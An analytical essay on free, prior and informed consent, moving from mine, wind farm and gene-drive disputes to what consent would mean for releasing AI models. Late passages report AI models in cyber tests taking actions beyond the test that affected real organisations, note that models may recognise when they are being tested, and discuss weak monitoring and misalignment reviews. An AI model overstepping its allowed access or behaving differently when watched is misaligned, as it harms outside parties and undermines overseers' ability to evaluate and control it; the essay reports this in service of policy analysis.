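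The two herding groups settled with the wind farm companies in December 2023 and March 2024, after state mediation. In the first settlement, the southern group got about 7 million kroner a year, a share of the electricity and a veto over any extension beyond the wind farm's 25-year operating period. The state undertook to find more winter pasture, aiming to have it ready for the winter of 2026–27. The herders can refuse the next wind farm on the site, but the one the court ruled against can run until the mid-2040s.

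### During operation: Cobre Panamá

Cobre Panamá is an open-pit copper mine near Panama's Caribbean coast. Its Canadian owner, First Quantum Minerals, and its partners had invested about $10 billion in it. It began producing in 2019 and soon accounted for roughly 5% of the country's economy and more than 1% of the world's mined copper.

The mine operated for years even though Panama's Supreme Court had found the 1997 law behind its concession unconstitutional. Production continued while the government and the company negotiated a new contract. The legislature approved that contract on 20 October 2023, and the president signed it the same day. It gave the company a renewable 20-year term in return for at least $375 million a year.

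Protests began at once and lasted more than a month. Teachers, construction workers, students, environmentalists and Indigenous groups blocked roads across the country, and a motorist shot and killed two protesters at one roadblock. Fishing boats blockaded the mine's port, cutting off coal for its power station and forcing the company to stop production. On 28 November the Supreme Court announced that the new contract was unconstitutional as well, and President Laurentino Cortizo said the mine would close.

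This was a national refusal rather than FPIC. Nobody had asked the communities around the mine to decide collectively, with a right to say no, and some of the people nearest to it depended on its wages. The people who closed it were mostly citizens from other parts of Panama, who used strikes, blockades and the courts. They objected to how the government had made the deal and to foreign control of the country's minerals as much as to the damage to the forest.

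Thousands of workers lost their jobs when the mine closed, and Panama's economic growth fell from about 7% in 2023 to under 3% in 2024. First Quantum began arbitration and sought at least $20 billion. Franco-Nevada, a Canadian company that had paid in advance for a share of the mine's gold and silver, claimed another $5 billion.

A closed mine also needs maintenance. Rain on exposed ore can produce acid that runs into rivers, and the huge store of waste rock and water needs constant inspection. The company reported spending well over $10 million a month on upkeep. In May 2025 the government approved a maintenance plan that let the company export more than 120,000 tonnes of copper concentrate stranded at the site since the blockade.

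By then the two sides were moving towards talks. In March 2025 First Quantum agreed to drop one arbitration and suspend another, which President José Raúl Mulino had demanded before he would negotiate. Franco-Nevada suspended its claim a few months later. Mulino, who took office in 2024, had suggested reopening the mine to close it properly. At the end of 2025 the mine was still shut, and an environmental audit was due before any decision on a restart. The protesters had stopped production but had no formal say in whether it would resume.

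### Does leverage fall as money is spent?

These cases suggest that affected people lose bargaining power as the developer spends money. A company that has only drawn up plans can go elsewhere, but one with a finished plant has debts to repay, staff to protect and a legal claim for compensation. Its customers and the government's budget may also depend on it.

| Case | Already spent or built | Who refused | What happened |
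|---|---|---|---|
| Niyamgiri | A refinery, but no mine | 12 village assemblies | No mine so far; company asking again in 2026 |
| Lincolnshire | Studies and talks | County council | Search there ended the same week |
| UN-REDD in Panama | About two years of a $5.3 million programme | Seven peoples' joint body | New work suspended, then new terms |
| Fosen | Two finished wind farms | Reindeer herders, through the courts | Turbines kept running; payments and a later veto |
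| Cobre Panamá | About $10 billion, mine in production | A national protest movement and the Supreme Court | Mine closed; restart under discussion |

The first four rows fit the pattern fairly well, but the last does not. Protesters in Panama closed the project with by far the most money invested in it, while the Fosen herders won in Norway's highest court but could not stop any turbines. This is probably because enough people protested in Panama to bring the country to a halt, while the few herding families at Fosen could only embarrass their government.

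I think refusal becomes more expensive as more money is spent, and a group's size and allies determine whether it can make anyone bear that expense. Lincolnshire could leave at the cost of a yearly grant. Panama lost a large part of its economy and faced claims worth a substantial share of its annual output. A small community facing costs on Panama's scale has little chance of prevailing alone, even with the law on its side.

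Building the cheaper or less controversial part of a project first also creates pressure to approve the rest. Vedanta's refinery gave it a reason to keep asking to mine Niyamgiri after the villages had refused, and Agarwal cited the plant in 2026 as an example of what industry could do for the region. Bolivia's government created similar pressure when it started the highway on either side of TIPNIS.

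Early refusals have a different weakness in that they seldom settle the matter. West Cumbria refused in 2013 and is now the only candidate left. The Dongria Kondh may have to defend a vote that some of today's adults were too young to cast. A developer can ask again whenever the government or the price of aluminium changes, but once a community agrees, it is usually not asked again.

Five cases cannot establish any of this firmly. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened. Communities that refused early and lost, or whose quiet refusal sent a company elsewhere, leave much less of a record. In most of the IFC projects that Salcito reviewed, there is no sign that anyone had a real chance to refuse. The effect of a project's stage is also hard to separate from other differences between the cases, such as the strength of the courts, the flaw in Panama's mining contract and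 how easily a forest programme can pause. A proper test would need a list of refusals compiled before anyone knew their outcomes.

### One consent or several?

Lawmakers choose the stages at which a community can refuse a project. Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act of 1976 originally let the traditional owners of Aboriginal land, through a land council that represents them, refuse both mineral exploration and the mining that might follow. Parliament removed the second refusal in 1987. Owners can still refuse exploration, but once they agree to it, they cannot refuse a mine. They can negotiate its terms, and an arbitrator can settle them if the talks fail.

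Mining companies have a sensible argument for the change. Exploration usually finds nothing, and few would pay for it if the owners could then refuse to let them mine a worthwhile deposit. Without a second chance to refuse, though, the owners have to decide before anyone knows whether there is any ore, how large the pit would be or where the waste would go, so their consent comes early but is poorly informed.

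Britain's repository rules put the last decision much later. Residents vote only after the developer has studied the rock and drilled deep boreholes, and after they have had the chance to question independent experts at public expense. Their councils can withdraw at any point. This gives residents a far better idea of what they are agreeing to, but the developer may spend a decade and a great deal of money on a site and then be refused.

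Neither arrangement lets people reconsider after construction starts, when they would learn what living with the project is like. Separate consent to each phase, which the UN Expert Mechanism prefers, would let them do so, but only if work can stop between phases without ruining what has already been done. A mine that expands pit by pit might meet that condition, but a half-full waste repository would not, and refusing consent at that point could be more dangerous than continuing.

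The Northern Territory law protects an early refusal better than the rules in Odisha or England do. If the traditional owners refuse exploration, the company must normally wait five years before applying again, although the federal government can override the refusal in the national interest.

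## Whose consent would an AI release need?

A land council can trace the traditional owners of a mining site, and an English council can list the voters in a ward. It is much harder to say who should decide about an AI system that a company releases in many countries on the same day. European law already lets some individuals refuse, but it leaves out many of the people a release affects.

### What individuals can already refuse

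The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows developers to test high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, on real people before putting them on the market. Article 61 normally requires each participant's informed consent. Participants can leave at any time, without giving a reason and without any disadvantage. The tester must also tell them how to ask for the system's decisions about them to be reversed or ignored. Police may test without consent only if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test has no negative effect on the people involved.

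These rights are about as strong as a patient's, but they end with the test, which can last up to six months, or a year with an extension. A job applicant who could have withdrawn from the test has weaker protections against the finished product, such as a right to challenge some decisions that a computer makes alone.

EU data protection law also lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Companies can rely on their "legitimate interests" instead, as Meta did in 2025 when it began training AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in Europe. Users could object, but Meta did not need consent from those who didn't.

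### People who never use the system

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that better consent forms could solve the problem, partly because one person's consent burdens others. If I share my data, a company can infer things about people who have shared nothing, and I have no authority to accept that on their behalf. Lazar considers the lack of alternatives even more serious. Consent counts morally only if a person could reasonably have refused, and opting out of digital life altogether is too great a sacrifice to be a reasonable option.

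In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) describes a software assistant that posts a photo of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice has agreed to this, but her friends have not. Singh argues that, ideally, everyone an action might harm should consent to it. That is feasible for five people in a photo, but not for everyone whose job, election or bank account an AI system might affect.

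Many of these people have no dealings with the developer. Lazar describes Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, in which an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people it wrongly identified as having been overpaid benefits. They were not its users, so they had no terms to refuse. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, count loan applicants among the people a bank's algorithm affects, and suggest that the loved ones of ChatGPT's users may be among those ChatGPT affects. They propose letting all such people report problems to a body that looks for patterns and acts on them. This would help find out who is affected, but a report comes after the harm and does not oblige anyone to stop.

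Lazar's own answer is authorisation, which he describes as similar to consent but collective and exercised through institutions. A political community permits someone to hold power over it, on certain conditions, and can withdraw that permission. Authorisation must be public, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it is still in force. His argument concerns power that people use to govern others, so it fits a benefits algorithm or a social network's moderation system better than a chatbot that helps someone write emails. Under his account, a community can also authorise a system that some of its members reject.

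### Why not give everyone a veto?

Medicine gives patients a veto, even though they are usually not experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts this with democracy, where decisions rest on the judgement of many. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that the medical model does not carry over to engineering projects, land use and other decisions that affect whole groups.

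One of his reasons is that requiring everyone's consent gives each person a veto. A resident who refuses a power station stops it for everybody, whereas a patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation. In a large group, someone will almost certainly refuse. If a project affects 50,000 people and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is less than 1%. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, it is effectively zero, even if the chatbot is very good for nearly all of them.

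Hansson also points out that nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group. He objects that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they ought to help shape the alternatives. I think this last point matters most for AI, because by the time a company announces a model, it has usually decided what the model is for. Hansson accepts, though, that consent may suit a company's dealings with individuals, such as its customers and employees.

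The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel agrees that individual consent is the wrong test, but he tries to keep what it protects. He treats the introduction of any new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects will come to light only in use. This makes full information impossible as well as unanimity. He proposes 16 conditions for such an experiment, and four of them do the work that consent does in a medical trial:

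- The people exposed to the technology receive information about it.
- Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
- The people exposed can influence how it is set up, monitored and stopped.
- They can withdraw from it.

Approval by a legitimate body removes the individual veto, but it could also let a majority impose the risks on a few. Van de Poel therefore adds that vulnerable people should be protected, risks and benefits should be divided fairly, and harm should be reversed, or compensated where reversal is impossible. He does not treat these conditions as a checklist, and a strong enough moral reason can override any of them.

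The withdrawal condition raises Hansson's problem again. A person can stop using a sunscreen that contains nanoparticles, but nobody can withdraw from a nuclear meltdown. Similarly, a user can close a chatbot, but a person whom a fraudster targets with that chatbot cannot opt out. People who cannot withdraw individually can only do so together, as a community.

### Which community?

Users are the easiest group to identify, because the developer has their accounts. From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to end these votes. About 670,000 people voted on the proposal, 88% of them against, but the threshold was around 300 million, so Facebook went ahead. A vote of users also excludes everyone who is affected by an AI system but doesn't use it.

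A city or a state has elected representatives and a defined territory. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on studies with Montréal residents, argues that cities should commission the AI systems that shape public space and periodically recommission them, with contracts that can expire. The supplier would then have to ask for consent again, as at the renewal points that the UN Expert Mechanism wants for Indigenous consent. However, a city's control is mostly limited to what it buys. San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, but residents and private companies could still use it.

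A national parliament can pass laws that bind companies, and most people would probably consider it democratically legitimate. But political philosophers have long questioned whether living under a government amounts to consenting to it. John Locke held that government rests on the consent of the governed, but also that people consent tacitly just by living in a country. Singh cites Hanna Pitkin's criticism that this makes consent meaningless, since people who do not consent are governed in the same way as people who do. A parliament that approves an AI release has the same problem with those who voted against it, and a much larger one with foreigners, who had no vote.

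Some harms from an AI release could reach every country, and no institution can consent for humanity. If each of the UN's 193 member states had a veto, one government could block a medicine or a translation tool for the rest. A majority vote would include many unelected governments. At present the most permissive country decides, because a developer needs only one that will let it go ahead.

Citizens' assemblies are one way around the shortage of institutions. Organisers choose members by lottery, so that they resemble the population, and give them time to hear experts and discuss the issue. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered abortion in 2016 and 2017, and its recommendations led to the referendum of May 2018, in which 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change selected 100 people from around the world.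 Assemblies let people help to shape the options, as Hansson demands, but their members have no mandate from everyone else. Irish voters made the final decision, but nobody could have arranged a worldwide vote to follow the Global Assembly.

### The gene drive precedent

Gene drives raise a similar problem. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more offspring than chance would allow, so it becomes more common with each generation. Researchers hope to use one to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. The insects would cross village and national boundaries, and residents who disagreed could not opt out.

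In November 2018 the countries that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that governments should consider releasing organisms with gene drives only after assessing the risks, putting measures in place to limit the damage, and addressing the consent of the Indigenous peoples and local communities that might be affected. The consent clause applies only "where appropriate" and in line with national law. It lets governments choose "approval and involvement" instead of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), and it requires only that consent be "sought or obtained".

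Campaigners did not get the moratorium they wanted, but Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that they hailed the decision as a landmark. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, told its readers that governments now had to seek the approval of affected communities, which is a generous reading of the text. In July 2026 an Indigenous forum at the convention, IIFB (2026), asked governments to respect FPIC for engineered microbes and corals too. In August, the opening words of the Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision on the subject, *Synthetic biology* (2026), were still in brackets, which negotiators use to mark text they have not agreed.

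The best record of a community deciding for itself comes from Bana, a village of about 130 households in Burkina Faso. Target Malaria, a research consortium funded by the Gates Foundation, wanted to release sterile, genetically modified male mosquitoes there, which carried no gene drive. The release was meant to measure how long the mosquitoes lived and how far they flew, so the village could expect no protection from malaria.

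Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021) describe how they prepared for the release in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*. Researchers first studied who held power in the village of Bana and which groups had none. They wrote a glossary with residents for ideas the local language had no words for, and put on a play. Residents helped design the decision procedure and confirmed at a village meeting who could speak for them. In 2018 four representatives signed for the village: the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council. The project released about 6,400 modified male mosquitoes on 1 July 2019.

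Before the release, the team surveyed the village, interviewing the head of each household where possible. Of 148 people, 143 (about 97%) agreed with the research. Only 76 of 126 (60%, although the paper gives 56%) could describe what the release involved, so many people supported something they could not explain. Plenty of patients would do no better after signing a hospital consent form. But the project ran the survey itself, and people may hesitate to criticise researchers they have known for years.

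Critics said that the signatories had not understood what they were signing. *Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment* quotes a Bana representative who complained that the researchers "didn't tell us about the risks, only the advantages". The article casts doubt on the broader criticism because the villagers' knowledge of mosquitoes had improved greatly since 2014. But villagers could learn how malaria spreads without learning the risks of the release, so the improvement does not answer the representative's complaint.

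Target Malaria and two African research organisations asked a group of experts what should happen when gene drive mosquitoes can spread by themselves. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) reports their conclusions. The experts preferred "community agreement" to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), partly because the project was not working in areas with recognised Indigenous peoples. They said a community should have repeated chances to change or end its agreement. For places that the mosquitoes might reach later, they suggested a lighter procedure, perhaps through local authorities. They could not say what to do if the area included many communities that disagreed with each other.

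In July 2025, Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved another small release, as did a health research ethics committee, and Target Malaria (2025) says the villages agreed. These modified mosquitoes, which also had no gene drive, were designed to produce mostly male offspring. On 11 August the team released 16,000 of them at Souroukoudingan, according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025). But the authorities ordered the team to stop a week later, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the whole project. APA News (2025) reported that officials had sealed the facilities and would destroy the remaining samples.

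The reasons Burkina Faso halted the anti-malaria gene drive project are disputed. *Burkina* (Patinvoh, 2025) found no reasons in the ministry's announcement. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reported that a disinformation campaign preceded a raid on the laboratory, and that the government cited a lack of public support. *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (AFP, 2025) placed the decision alongside other pressure by the country's military rulers on foreign-backed organisations.

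The village had a procedure for giving consent, and the state overrode that consent without having to ask whether the village had changed its mind. This is hard to describe as the nation withdrawing consent, because a military government is not democratically legitimate in van de Poel's sense. But the wider public also had a reasonable grievance, because before the 2019 release the project had reached it mainly through radio, newspapers and press releases, while Bana had meetings as often as every week.

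An AI release has no village at its centre, so nearly everyone is in the position of the people downwind, for whom the experts could suggest only the lighter procedure. The halt in Burkina Faso was also easy in one respect, because mosquitoes without a gene drive die out by themselves. Mosquitoes with one could have persisted after the ministry closed the laboratory.

### Where FPIC already applies to AI

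Some of the resources used for AI come from Indigenous land, where free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) applies as it would to a mine. In late 2024 the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a data centre complex in northern Alberta with a planned 7.5 gigawatts of power, more than many cities use. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation regards the area as part of its traditional territory. In January 2025 its chief, Sheldon Sunshine, wrote an open letter to Alberta's premier objecting that the province was promoting the project without consulting the nation, and raising concerns about water.

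The nation probably has a right to be consulted but not to refuse, as in the Canadian cases over mines and nuclear waste. Even if it won completely, it would control only a building, not AI. The developer could build elsewhere, and people at Sturgeon Lake would still be affected by the same models as everyone else.

Data is the other direct case. Article 11 of the UN Declaration requires states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken from Indigenous peoples without FPIC. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applies a similar principle. It collected hundreds of hours of spoken Māori from volunteers, built its own speech recognition, and licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. In 2022, OpenAI published Whisper, a speech model whose training data included Māori. Te Hiku's staff then asked where the recordings had come from and who had given permission.

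Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) probably fits the collection of language data better than any other part of AI development, because a people can identify its language much more easily than humanity can identify its interests. The company has to ask before it copies the data, though, because recordings already on the web are easy to take.

### Should everyone have FPIC?

The argument for extending free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) beyond Indigenous peoples is that a fishing family that loses its river suffers much the same loss whether or not it is Indigenous. FAO takes roughly this view, and some certification schemes already apply it. An AI release may affect people everywhere, most of whom no one has asked for consent, and FPIC is the most detailed account available of how to ask properly.

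The argument against extending free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) to the whole public is that it was developed for Indigenous peoples rather than as a general theory of good decisions. Mebratu-Tsegaye and Kazemi (2020), in a report for the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment, describe it as the result of a "hard-fought struggle" by Indigenous movements. It requires governments to give up power to peoples who have historically had little. If FPIC came to mean asking the whole public, companies and governments could treat Indigenous peoples as one more interest group. A government might even treat a national vote as consent to a data centre on land whose own people had refused it.

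This worry seems to me well founded, even if everyone acts in good faith. Eight billion people cannot give collective consent the way a village can, so a universal version of FPIC would soon be weakened, and developers would then cite the weaker version in Alberta as well. It is better to borrow parts of FPIC, such as asking early and accepting a refusal, and give the result another name, as Target Malaria did with "community agreement". However, a new name has no UN declaration behind it, and whoever coins it can decide what it means. Whatever the general standard is called, it should not override an Indigenous people's own refusal.

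### Why a poll is not consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Requiring public buy-in comes close to requiring prior consent, but the statement does not say who the public is or how it would express its agreement.

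Polls are the obvious way to gauge public consent. In the United States, surveys regularly find more adults worried about AI than excited by it. People in much of Asia and Latin America tend to be more hopeful than people in Europe and North America. A global average would hide that difference and mostly reflect the views of the most populous countries.

A poll can be good evidence that a government or company lacks support, but it does not count as permission. The people in the sample have no authority to consent for anyone else. They usually answer a general question on the spot, rather than one about a particular release, and nothing happens if they say no. They also cannot withdraw a yes unless a pollster asks them again.

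The answers also depend on what people hear just beforehand. *Awareness, Risk Perceptions and Acceptability of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes for Malaria Control*, a survey in Mali, found that 77% of household heads accepted modified mosquitoes, although few had heard of them before the interviewer read a standard explanation. The article presents the figure as support for the general idea. A company that wrote its own explanation of a new AI model could probably get a similar result.

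Surveys are more useful alongside a real decision. In Bana the representatives had already signed, and the survey checked whether the rest of the village agreed with them. The team then asked the representatives to confirm their approval before it released the mosquitoes.

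## What would "free", "prior" and "informed" mean for an AI release?

Target Malaria could tell the villagers of Bana what it would release, where, and in roughly what numbers. An AI developer asking for the same kind of permission before training a model would have to describe something that does not exist yet. Developers find out what a model can do by training and then testing it, and users keep finding new abilities after release. People who are asked early therefore know little about what they are accepting, and by the time they can know more, the model is already finished.

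### Prior: when is early enough?

A developer usually makes up to five decisions on the way to a full release. It first decides to train the model, which means adjusting the model's weights using enormous amounts of text and other data. It then decides to let its own staff use the model, to give selected outsiders access, and to open access to everyone. Some developers also decide to publish the weights, often on the same day that they open access to everyone.

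| Decision | What the developer knows by then | What people could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned size, data and purpose | The training run, or the use of their data |
| Internal use | First test results | Any use, or risky uses |
| Limited release | More tests, reports from a few outsiders | Wider release |
| General release | What millions of users discover | New functions, new versions, continued service |
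| Publication of weights | Much the same | Nothing, once the files are out |

Under FPIC, the first request for consent comes before any decision that lets a proposal go ahead, which for AI means before training. A company that has finished training has spent the money and has a product to sell, so it will keep asking, as Vedanta did with its refinery. Waiting until after training is worst for people whose words or voices are in the training data. As Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?*, a model keeps the influence of that data after a person withdraws consent. Even retraining may not remove every trace.

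But consent before training has the same weakness as the Northern Territory's consent to mineral exploration, because people must give it before anyone knows what will be found. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's overall performance, but not which skills it will bring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Other abilities are discovered only after release. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question raised the score of an OpenAI model, already on sale, from about 18% to 79% on a set of arithmetic problems.

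It is probably best for the developer to ask at each stage for consent to the next stage only, as the UN Expert Mechanism prefers for large projects. Agreement to training would then not count as agreement to release, and the developer would have to accept that it might spend heavily on a model and be refused permission to release it.

The public is most likely to overlook the internal-use stage, although it can affect outsiders. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*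 (2026) describes four other tests in which its models got into other organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August.

Asking the public before every experiment would be unworkable at the current scale of testing. Anthropic's search for similar incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. People could more easily consent to standing conditions for all testing, such as a ban on connecting models to the open internet. The British institute no longer connects them by default in its hacking tests.

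Few such conditions bind the companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that one of Anthropic's two safety policies has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needs the flexibility.

In the United States, government review comes late. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to models up to 30 days before release (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). By then training is over and staff may have used the model for months. Prior consent matters most for publishing weights, because little can be withdrawn afterwards, yet the framework leaves out open models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). One defence would be that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese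 companies, which a voluntary American scheme would not reach.

### Informed: what would people need to know?

The UN Expert Mechanism's list of what a community should learn carries over fairly easily to a model. Developers already publish some of this information in three kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests run on it. In a risk report, published every few months, a company argues that the danger from all of its models is acceptable. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities would make the company add protections or stop.

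| UN item | For an AI model | What leading developers tend to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | What it can do and what it learned from | Many test results, little about the data |
| Size | Weights, computing power, expected users | Often nothing about the first two |
| Pace | How fast abilities are growing, when the next model comes | General statements |
| Reversibility | What the developer could undo, and how fast | Retirement dates for old models, rarely a plan for withdrawal |
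| Scope | Countries, uses, products built on it | Lists of countries and forbidden uses |

Some of the gaps are deliberate. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

Anthropic is a good test case because it publishes more than most. Its August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that it disclosed more than it had to. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models, also read the internal version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's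 Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too reassured.

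About two weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report on this point. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. The public sentence was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

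Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious point, since the people most likely to refuse consent are also those who least want the race to speed up. But this does not mean the company should choose who sees the evidence. The IFC also holds records of consent that it will not publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether they show anything.

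One option is to give confidential access to experts chosen by the affected people. METR's role comes close to this, but Anthropic engaged METR and had the right to veto the October review. Anthropic made no redactions. Outside review can still improve what the public learns. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

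Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing far more of the evidence itself. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She also notes that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have less to gain from speed, so they would probably weigh risk against speed differently. Most people will never read the evidence, so FPIC would require a plain-language version and money for independent advice, such as British communities get when they consider a nuclear waste site.

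A developer cannot disclose what it has not noticed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). Informed consent therefore requires developers to keep telling people, after they consent, about discoveries that might change their minds.

The US government has released even less about its testing framework. The companies that take part know the rules, but Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish them. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law. In September it narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the legal authority for it, the "trusted partners" it names and the terms of a related information-sharing scheme. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records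 it had found, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did so despite a September agreement with the group.

Officials may have good reasons to hide how they test a model for, say, hacking skills, but there seems to be less reason to hide which models the rules cover or what law they are based on. Gizmodo reported that officials have also told the government's own testing centre to pause its public reports on models. People asked to accept a release because of this review would have to take its existence, standards and results on trust.

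### Free: could anyone say no?

FPIC requires that people face no threats and help set the timetable. AI companies seldom threaten anyone, but competition also creates pressure. Amodei's strategy is to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, which he says works far better if the company is at the frontier. A public deciding whether to accept a model then faces the argument that if it refuses, someone less careful will release something similar.

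That is a prediction, not a threat, and it may be true. But every developer can say it about every model, so it would justify any release. Governments make the same argument about other states. The AI Now Institute recounts that the current US administration at first favoured light regulation to help its companies compete with Chinese ones. The pressure is real, but developers can sometimes resist it. Cotra writes that after this year's incidents both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A public could also agree to refuse a release for as long as other countries hold back too.

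At work the pressure is more direct. In 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not signing up for AI coding tools. If an employee in that position clicks "I agree", the click is not evidence of consent. European data protection authorities hold that workers can rarely consent freely to an employer's use of their data, because they depend on the employer for their living.

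Hollywood's writers got further by negotiating together. After striking for nearly five months in 2023, they won an agreement that studios cannot require writers to use AI software. Writers who decline keep their jobs and their pay. Few other workers have a union that can shut down their industry.

The writers gained what EU data protection law requires for consent to be free, the ability to refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". People who refuse an AI system will miss its benefits, but that is no more a detriment than missing the electricity from a dam they turned down. The detriment comes when they lose something they already had. A bank's customers are free to refuse its new chatbot while the bank keeps its telephone line, but not once it closes the line. Refusal without detriment therefore requires somebody to pay to keep the older service running, which becomes more expensive as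 fewer people use that service and dependence on the new one grows.

Refusal would still carry some detriment. If a country refuses a model that makes foreign firms more productive, its own firms may lose orders. Nobody would have coerced them, but no consent procedure could protect them from that loss.

### Can people consent to what its makers cannot predict?

Even a company that asked early, published its evidence and put no pressure on anyone could not say what its model would do. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who agrees to recordings for audiobooks, when a model trained on them could later produce hate speech in the actor's voice. They are writing about personal data, but the difficulty applies to entire models. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that helps with AI research might improve suddenly.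 If informed consent requires knowing what will happen, better disclosure won't be enough, because nobody knows.

People do consent to uncertain things, however. A volunteer in the first human trial of a drug cannot know what it will do, and neither can the doctors. The volunteer agrees to a dose, monitoring, conditions for stopping the trial, and a right to leave. These terms matter. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, within little more than an hour of one another, and all six were in intensive care within a day. An inquiry recommended leaving time between the first volunteers in such trials, which could have spared most of the men even though nobody had predicted the reaction.

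An AI release could work in the same way. People would consent to limits on the release, such as a maximum number of users or no access to the open internet. They would also consent to triggers, such as a test result or a confirmed incident, that oblige the developer to pause, and to an exit plan that states what the developer will switch off and how quickly. A citizens' assembly could judge these terms without understanding how the model works. Reversibility would become the most important item on the UN's list.

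The trigger is the weak point, because somebody has to be able to tell when the model has reached it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By Brinsa's account, METR's main estimate was that one index of Anthropic's capabilities was rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a trigger set at double the old speed might or might not have gone off. Tests of a model's behaviour are also flawed because the model may recognise that it is being tested, as METR (2026) pointed out in a March review.

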